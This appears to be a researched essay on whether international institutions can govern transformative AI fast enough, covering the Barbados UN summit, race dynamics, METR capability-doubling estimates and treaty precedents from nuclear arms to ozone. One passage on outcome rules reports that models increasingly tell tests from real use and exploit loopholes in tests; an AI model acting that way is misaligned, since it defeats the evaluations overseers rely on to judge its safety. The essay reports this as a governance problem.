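# Can international institutions keep pace with transformative AI?

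## What does it take for an institution to govern a dangerous technology?

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the world's governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. He was speaking in Barbados at an AI safety summit that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. According to Arab News, he said the framework should be "globally inclusive and principles-based", with independent and credible oversight. He said it was needed because the ability to govern the technology has to evolve as quickly as the technology itself, The Brussels Times reported.

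Guterres, whose term ends in December, made some fairly concrete requests, including that independent examiners test advanced models and that countries report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. He has no power to order these measures. The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

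Governments have spent decades trying to control nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases through common rules, with mixed results. Advanced AI poses the same difficulty, and the technology may also change a good deal while governments are negotiating.

### Institutions, transformative AI and catastrophe

An *international institution* is a lasting set of rules through which states coordinate, with or without an organisation. Treaties, UN agencies and regular summits are all examples. In *International Institutions* (1988), the political scientist Robert Keohane also defined institutions by their rules, which can be unwritten but must last, give participants roles and shape what they expect of one another. One of his examples is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a set of trade rules that governments maintained for nearly half a century without a formal organisation.

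*Institutional strength* is the authority, money and enforcement power with which an institution can make states and companies comply. *Institutional capacity* is strength together with the knowledge to see a problem and the speed to act on it in time. An institution can have strength but lack capacity. From 1977 Canada had strength in the form of exclusive jurisdiction over the cod fishery within 200 miles of its coast. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) describes how government scientists estimated that the stock was recovering, and officials set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. The estimates treated several distinct cod populations as one and relied on data from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever-smaller fish, doubted the estimates, but nobody used what they knew, and the fishery collapsed.

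*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most research and economic work. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the foundation published in 2016, lists several ways for AI to qualify. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, which then transforms the world. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself cause a change that large. The term is defined by AI's effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do any intellectual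 task a human can. An AI system could be transformative while falling well short of that.

The bar for calling AI "transformative" is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or either world war. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" typically mean something far smaller than the first.

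A *catastrophe* is harm on a global scale from which recovery would be very slow or impossible, including human extinction. In 2022 Congress adopted a similar definition with a somewhat lower threshold. The US Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm human civilisation or set it back at the global scale, so a global setback can qualify even if the world recovers within a few years. It uses a separate term, existential risk, for extinction. Its examples of global catastrophic risks include nuclear war, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and threats from emerging technologies.

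### Five abilities

An institution's capacity to govern a dangerous technology depends on whether it can notice a problem, decide what to do, enforce the decision and revise it later, and whether the people who live under its rules accept it as legitimate. Dietz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from research on fisheries, forests and other shared resources, though their list also includes physical infrastructure and ways of dealing with conflict.

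The familiar body for noticing dangers is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess the published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, so negotiators start from facts their own governments have already accepted. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) takes the IPCC as a precedent for a commission on advanced AI, but cautions that climate science was a mature field, whereas there was still little research on advanced AI for a commission to assess. Noticing dangers also takes people on the ground, and poorer countries have few of them. A UN official at the Barbados summit said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six (Mediafax, *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*).

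The UN Security Council has the power to decide only when none of its five permanent members objects. Nine of its fifteen votes are then enough to bind every UN member. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, but it could impose none on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because Russia has a veto.

Enforcement requires both detecting violations and punishing them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can do only the first. Its inspectors check that nuclear material is where a government says it is. If they find a discrepancy, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment. Dietz and colleagues found that among people who share a fishery or a pasture, it generally works best to punish a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily. Even light punishments are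 hard to arrange between states, which Dietz and colleagues identify as a major problem for international agreements.

An institution needs a way to revise its rules, because the people who write them will have got something wrong. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a vote that binds all of them, without each parliament having to ratify the change. Few treaties allow this, and most need a new round of ratification, which can take years.

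Legitimacy is harder to define, but its absence is easy to see in poor compliance. Officials in Maine imposed limits on inshore ground fish using models that fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. The state's lobster fishers had a large say in their own rules and followed them very well. Among global bodies, the UN General Assembly has the best claim to legitimacy because each of its 193 members has one vote, but it can seldom bind any of them. The Security Council can bind them all, but its permanent members are still the main victors of the Second World War. Around the time of the summit, Guterres said that international institutions reflect the world of 1945 and need reform, Mediafax reported.

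His appeal focuses on noticing danger and on legitimacy. Tests and incident reports would help governments spot problems early, and a framework open to everyone would be easier to accept. But a political declaration gives nobody the power to compel a company or a state, so national governments would still have to make and enforce the decisions.

That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because no single organisation needs to have all the abilities. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies could perform for AI, from building scientific consensus to controlling inputs such as computer chips, and divide them among four institutions. Dietz and colleagues go further and argue for many overlapping layers of rules, since single central authorities have often failed disastrously. They acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for small, local resources, and a determined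 developer could look for the gaps in a layered system.

They also find that a shared resource is easiest to govern when monitoring is cheap, outsiders are easy to keep out, users talk often enough to trust one another and support enforcement, and technology and economic conditions change at a moderate pace. Few real cases meet all of these conditions. AI plainly changes too fast, and whether outsiders could monitor it cheaply is disputed.

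### Why states that want restraint may still race

Ho and colleagues argue that national rules may not protect even the country that makes them, because AI products and the damage from accidents or misuse both cross borders. That gives states a reason to act together but does not ensure that they will.

Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each side's policy happens to suit the other, so neither has to change anything. Otherwise they need to cooperate, which means each side adjusts its behavior on condition that the other does too. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Two countries, A and B, are developing a powerful and risky technology, and each can either hold back for safety or race. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each country.

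| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which is why game theorists call the result an equilibrium. With many players, the same temptation becomes free-riding. Every country benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it holds back itself, so each would rather leave the restraint to the rest.

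An institution can change these payoffs by penalizing countries that race. Suppose inspectors catch a racing country with probability *q*, and the other members then impose a penalty worth *P* points. The penalty lowers the average payoff from racing by *q* × *P*. In the table, racing is always one point better than holding back, so holding back becomes the better choice when *q* × *P* is greater than 1. The penalty must therefore exceed 1 point if inspectors catch every violation, and 10 points if they catch one in ten, which is more than twice the largest payoff in the table. When verification (the means by which the parties check on each other) is poor, deterring a country from racing requires punishments that states are unlikely to impose, especially on a great power.

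This result depends on the payoffs in the table, though. Suppose that winning the race is dangerous because the winner has built something it cannot control, and change the 4s to 2s. Now a country that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2. It races only if it expects the other to race. The two governments would then mostly need reassurance, and a modest institution that lets each see what the other is doing might be enough. Ho and colleagues leave room for this possibility. They expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but they think the safety of advanced systems could be an interest the major powers share.

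Which version fits depends on what leaders believe about the prize and the danger, and Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* shows how widely they disagreed in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not back the proposal and said that every company has to make sure its own technology is safe. President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Someone who takes that view sees no gain in mutual restraint, so he sees no dilemma to solve and nothing for an institution to enforce. This is one reason the ability to notice a problem and get rivals to agree that it exists comes before the other abilities.

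### Great-power conflict, climate change and AI

The three dangers make different demands on institutions. A nuclear war could begin and largely end within hours. Nine states have the weapons, two of them hold most of the warheads, and experts largely agree on what the weapons do. The world has survived several near misses, but a full-scale war would leave little chance to learn from the mistake. Climate change builds up over decades and comes from every economy on earth, so no two countries could solve it alone. Scientists agree about the cause, and governments have time to correct a policy that fails, although much of the warming will last for centuries.

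Developers release more capable AI models every few months, which leaves far more time to respond than a missile launch does, but much less than states usually need to negotiate a treaty. For now, only a few actors are decisive. A panel of scientific experts found, according to Gulf Daily News, that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. This concentration may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only a giant company can afford to train today would cost a hundredth as much to train in four years.

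Scientific agreement on AI is also much weaker. In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was outpacing scientific understanding (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed AI and five other threats, including nuclear war and climate change, for the US government. They judged the uncertainty about AI too large to say with any confidence how much the risk was changing. Experts also disagree about the chance of recovering from an AI failure. Most AI failures so far have been repairable. Those who fear a loss of control think that one sufficiently bad failure would be permanent. If they are right, institutions cannot improve in the usual way, by reforming after a disaster.

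One remaining question is whether international institutions can become capable in time. Shouqing Zhu, an adviser at the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, asks this in Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?* and points out that industrialisation and global finance each eventually brought new rules. A separate question is whether capable institutions would be enough to avoid catastrophe. A body with all five abilities could still enforce the wrong rule, face a technical problem that nobody knows how to solve, or serve bad ends. Keohane warned against treating cooperation as good in itself, since predatory governments can cooperate in aggressive alliances, and rich countries can work together to extract resources from poor ones.

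## Is technology outrunning institutions, and by how much?

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. The idea is older than the current worry about AI. Adam Thierer, an American writer who is sceptical of technology regulation, thinks Larry Downes described it best, arguing in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. Downes was mostly cheerful about this, but Thierer writes on the Technology Liberation Front blog that most scholars of the subject are gloomy.

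Governments cannot solve the problem just by starting earlier, because of what is known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A city could have kept cars out of its centre fairly easily in 1905, but it had little reason to. By 1965 the smog and the accidents were obvious, but the city's suburbs depended on cars.

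The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several companies faced a version of this choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards without knowing whether the danger was real.

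### Where the time goes

*Response time* is the time between the first clear sign of a problem and a rule that is in force and applied. In that time, governments have to notice the problem, decide what to do and put the decision into practice, so passing laws faster helps little if nobody has noticed the problem.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, separates three delays in governing robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. *Observational lag* is the time until officials can reliably see where firms are using the machines and how people's work is changing. *Institutional lag* is the time from a confirmed signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the workers and regions that lose out. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while the workers still pick and pack. Nobody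 loses a job, so employment figures stay the same, although hours and wages may already be changing.

Liu also usefully defines what counts as a response. A government must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal review, activate a funded programme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so the declaration from the Barbados summit would not end the lag for AI. Speed alone is not enough either, because a government can react quickly to the machines it knows about and miss most of the others. Liu does not measure any of these delays, and he acknowledges that robots running on general-purpose AI are still mostly in research, pilots or early sales.

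### A rule that takes 38 months

If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *r* months to make, the capability doubles *r*/*d* times in that time, growing by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*).

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it in June 2024, about 38 months later. If *d* is 6, the capability doubled 6.3 times in that period, growing about 80-fold. The 38 months cover only the time taken to decide on the law. According to Liu, some duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, and counting until then would make *r* about 80 months.

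Six months is a round figure for the doubling time, but measured estimates are available. The best known come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and estimates their *time horizons*. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner. METR (2026) estimated in January that the longest horizon of any model had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same method to a different set of tasks and finds a doubling every 4.8 months.

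| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, 2019–2025 | about 60-fold |
| 6 months | round number | about 80-fold |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons*, 2023–2026 | about 240-fold |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | about 450-fold |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | about 8,000-fold |

The 131-day figure is probably the most sensible, since it reflects recent progress without relying on only two years of models. It gives a factor of about 450. The factors in the table vary widely because *d* is in the exponent, so small differences in it change the result a great deal. The same is true of *r*. If the EU had taken 19 months instead of 38, the factor would have been about 21, because halving the exponent takes the square root of the result. Lawmakers would have had to finish in a little over four months for the capability to have only doubled.

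However, the calculation makes lawmakers look slower than they were, because it treats the text as fixed from the day of the proposal. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and the deal negotiators reached in December 2023 included such rules. The law was signed only about six months later. The relevant measure is the age of the information in a rule, which can be much less than the length of the procedure.

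### Why a benchmark is a poor guide to the need for rules

None of these factors means the world needs 450 times as much regulation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Most jobs are messier. The people METR timed also knew little about the projects beforehand, much like new hires, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time.

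The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

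The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates, after adjusting OpenAI's data, that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. If these ratios were constant, the doubling time would be the same for real work as for benchmarks. But Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, *d* is longer for real work than for benchmarks, and the factors in the table are too high.

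Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which every point marks the same gain. Temperature has such a scale, since every degree Celsius marks the same change. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not that it is 450 times better.

The need for rules depends on who uses a model, what they use it for and what can go wrong. A model that can write much longer programs may require no change to the law on medical advice. But a small improvement could let a novice make something dangerous, and a rule introduced after that would be late even if the benchmark score had barely risen.

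### How fast AI moved in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. According to Naam, about 5 points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. Fourteen points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which matches the 131 days. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR tested. The comparison also illustrates Lewis's point, since the same progress is a straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential on METR's. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where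 answers are easy to check.

Even specialists find the pace hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

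AI is now doing some of the work of developing AI, which could shorten *d* while *r* stays the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the research.

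METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October. It estimated that scores on the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026). If that is even roughly right, most of the extra productivity did not turn into faster progress.

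Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could help others go faster, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Governments are therefore late to see even how fast the technology is moving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

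### If technology sped up tenfold

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the pacing problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union all form within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

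MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but people do not. If people also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, the same history would just happen in less time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the century at its real pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They expect this because AI could greatly increase the world's research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends they cite, the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once the combined work of these AI researchers matches that of humans, total research effort would start growing far faster than it ever has, and a century of technological progress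 could fit into a decade.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. AI agents do a growing share of research tasks, and METR saw no significant bottleneck to faster progress at Anthropic over the next year. But large numbers of AI agents are less useful for research if they cannot tell which questions are worth asking. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress might slow when spending grows more slowly.

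MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that more research would not speed up every technology equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, but drug development would still depend on slow and expensive experiments. Robots need capital, safety certificates and changes to the buildings where they work. Software regulators might therefore face something like the tenfold acceleration, while factory regulators would not.

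MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that institutions will stay slow is only partly right. Legislative calendars are rigid, and most treaties need ratification. But the Security Council can act within days when its permanent members agree, as it did in 1990 when it imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Reaching agreement is usually the hard part, and an emergency can speed that up. AI tools may also help officials, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and fixed schedules to remain a bottleneck.

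The missile crisis is a slightly misleading example. Its 13 days depended on ships crossing the Atlantic and two leaders exchanging letters, and a burst of invention would not make either ten times faster. Crises would more plausibly last about as long as they do now but come more often, with newer weapons each time and less time in between to set up hotlines and negotiate treaties.

### Is the gap overstated?

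Some critics think the comparison is misguided because existing law already covers much of what AI can do. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts can handle new technologies with the general law of injury, contract and crime. Fraud law, for example, still applies when the fraudster uses a chatbot. He adds that new statutes tend to suit the companies that lobbied for them and then become hard to update. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

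This is a good answer for ordinary harms, and it means a count of new AI laws understates how much governance there is. It works less well for catastrophes, because a court can award damages only if a plaintiff survives and the defendant can pay. General law is also much weaker between countries, where the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

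A related objection is that some rules go out of date faster than others. A rule that refers to a technical feature needs rewriting as new models appear, while a rule that bans an outcome, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, does not. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after 38 months a developer could match the models the law was written for with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and the law would not apply to the new model.

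So the growth factor applies fully only to rules that name the quantity that is growing. Outcome rules have a different weakness because they depend on someone being able to tell whether a model will cause the outcome. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become harder to test reliably before release, because they more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An outcome rule may last for decades while the tests used to apply it need constant replacement.

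Rinehart also argues that delay can be valuable. He borrows the idea of a *real option* from finance, where a firm that postpones an investment keeps the right to make it later, when it knows more. A government that waits can also act on better information, whereas a bad law is hard to undo. Critics of the pacing problem tend to forget that this option can expire. Waiting makes sense if the time between a clear warning and serious harm is longer than the time needed to decide on a rule and apply it. That is true of most consumer products, but it would not be true of a dangerous model that could spread widely within weeks, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that acting becomes harder the longer one waits. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if there is still time to respond.

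Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, objects to the idea of a "law lag", in which technology advances on its own and the law trails behind. She argues that law and technology shape each other, so the lag is partly a result of political choices about which research to fund, what to permit and who pays for damage. Thierer, who disagrees with many scholars in Jasanoff's field about regulation, also rejects the idea that technology is beyond social control. He thinks technology drives social change but responds to social pressure, and he expects societies to muddle through as they have before.

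In terms of the formula, Jasanoff's point is that people can change *d*. It depends on how much companies invest, how many chips they can buy and what governments allow them to build. Either doubling *d* or halving *r* reduces the factor of 450 to about 21. A government that cannot legislate faster could, in principle, slow the technology instead. But one government acting alone may have little influence over the worldwide pace, and its rivals would still be tempted to race.

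## How quickly have international institutions been built, and did it take a disaster?

Governments acting together have taken between six months and 25 years to bring rules into force after a clear warning. The table gives the dates for five problems that writers on AI often use as precedents.

| Problem | First clear warning | Agreement | In force | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | June 1945: bomb scientists warn of an arms race | IAEA statute, October 1956; Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | July 1957; March 1970 | 12 years; 25 years |
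| Ozone layer | June 1974: chemists link CFCs to ozone loss | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989, with the first limits from July | 15 years |
| Nuclear accidents | April 1986: Chernobyl | Two conventions, September 1986 | October 1986; February 1987 | 6 months; 10 months |
| Bank failures | August 2007: credit markets seize up | Financial Stability Board, April 2009; Basel III capital rules, December 2010 | April 2009; January 2013 | 20 months; 5½ years |
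| Pandemics | January 2020: WHO declares COVID-19 an emergency | Pandemic agreement, May 2025, without a key annex | Not yet in force | Almost 7 years so far |

The start dates are debatable. Chernobyl came seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and counting from the earlier accident would give seven and a half years instead of six months. Some economists had also warned about the banks well before August 2007.

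Ratification takes less of the time than people tend to assume. KEI, an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, compiled the dates of about 50 treaties. For those on subjects other than intellectual property, the median time from agreement to entry into force was a little under two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months and the Montreal Protocol about 15. In the ozone case, 13 of the 15 years passed before governments would accept any international limits at all. Two years is still a long time for AI. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a capability would grow about 36-fold in KEI's median time.

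### Twenty-five years for the bomb

In June 1945 a group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of the weapons. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

The first attempt at nuclear control was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. It would have its own inspectors, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested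 its own bomb.

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its original purpose as promoting peaceful nuclear energy and limiting military use. The agency was much weaker than the one Baruch had proposed, because it owned no nuclear industry and could not punish anyone. Britain, France and China acquired the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready. Under the treaty, the five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them for the time being, and the other members promised not to get any.

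Hiroshima suggests that a disaster is not enough to produce rules. Few events have shown a danger more clearly, yet the plan for international control that followed failed within months. The bombing also showed how useful the weapon was to its owner, so a government could conclude either that nobody should have the bomb or that it needed one too. Stalin drew the second conclusion. By the late 1960s the incentives had changed, because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads and both wanted to keep other countries from getting any. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

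### Ozone, and a treaty that members can tighten by vote

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other governments were slower, and in March 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

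The ozone hole made the problem more vivid. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 based on a warning and a fairly good theory. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the hole, and nobody could identify a victim.

The agreement was modest. Developed countries had to cut their use of CFCs to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. The target soon looked inadequate, but the treaty contained an unusually quick way to correct it.

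The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) calls this procedure an adjustment. It starts with expert panels, which review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. The members can then consider a stricter limit on any chemical the treaty already covers, provided the secretariat has circulated the proposal six months before the meeting. They try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the rest. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and does not need ratification. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out. A country that objects can leave the treaty on a year's notice, though not in its first few years of membership.

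Most treaty bodies instead work by a *consensus rule*, under which any member can block an outcome by objecting. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can take effect faster than amendments because they skip ratification. At a meeting in London, members used an adjustment to replace the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They adopted it on 29 June 1990, and it came into force a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting they added new chemicals, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, through an amendment, which had to be ratified. It came into force only in 1992, according to a timeline from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. By then members were preparing to bring the end date for CFCs in developed countries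 forward again, to 1996.

An AI treaty could copy this clause, letting members vote to lower a computing-power threshold before it went out of date. Addressing a danger unrelated to computing power would still require an amendment. Governments would also have to accept in advance that others could outvote them, which is much easier for refrigerator gases than for a technology they consider vital to their security.

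### Fast and shallow, or slow and deep

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions at a special session in Vienna. Under the first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a country must report the time, place and nature of an accident if radioactive material could cross its border in significant amounts, according to the agency's summary. The second covers emergency help.

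The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force. It received that consent on the day it opened for signature and came into force 30 days later, according to an IAEA circular from November 1986. The negotiators also had voluntary guidelines to work from, which the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

But neither convention made any country build or run its reactors more safely. Governments agreed on a convention on reactor safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996, ten years after the accident. It relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. So the agreements governments reached quickly after Chernobyl were ones that demanded very little of them.

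The response to the financial crisis followed a similar course. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and by April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. New capital rules, called Basel III, took longer. They raised the minimum level of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Regulators published the rules in December 2010 and phased them in between 2013 and 2019. They did not finish the last part of the package until December 2017.

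The board and Basel III are soft law, meaning voluntary principles and codes, rather than *binding agreements*, which create legal obligations between states. Each country writes the bank rules into its own legislation. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that most major financial centres follow Basel III anyway. Basel III is therefore a useful precedent for AI, since it suggests that a treaty is not always necessary. But it depended on central banks and supervisors who already had legal power over the banks.

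### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. Although the harm was obvious, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) took until December 2021 to set up a negotiating body, which held 13 formal rounds before it finished a text in April 2025 (IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). A committee approved the text the next month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

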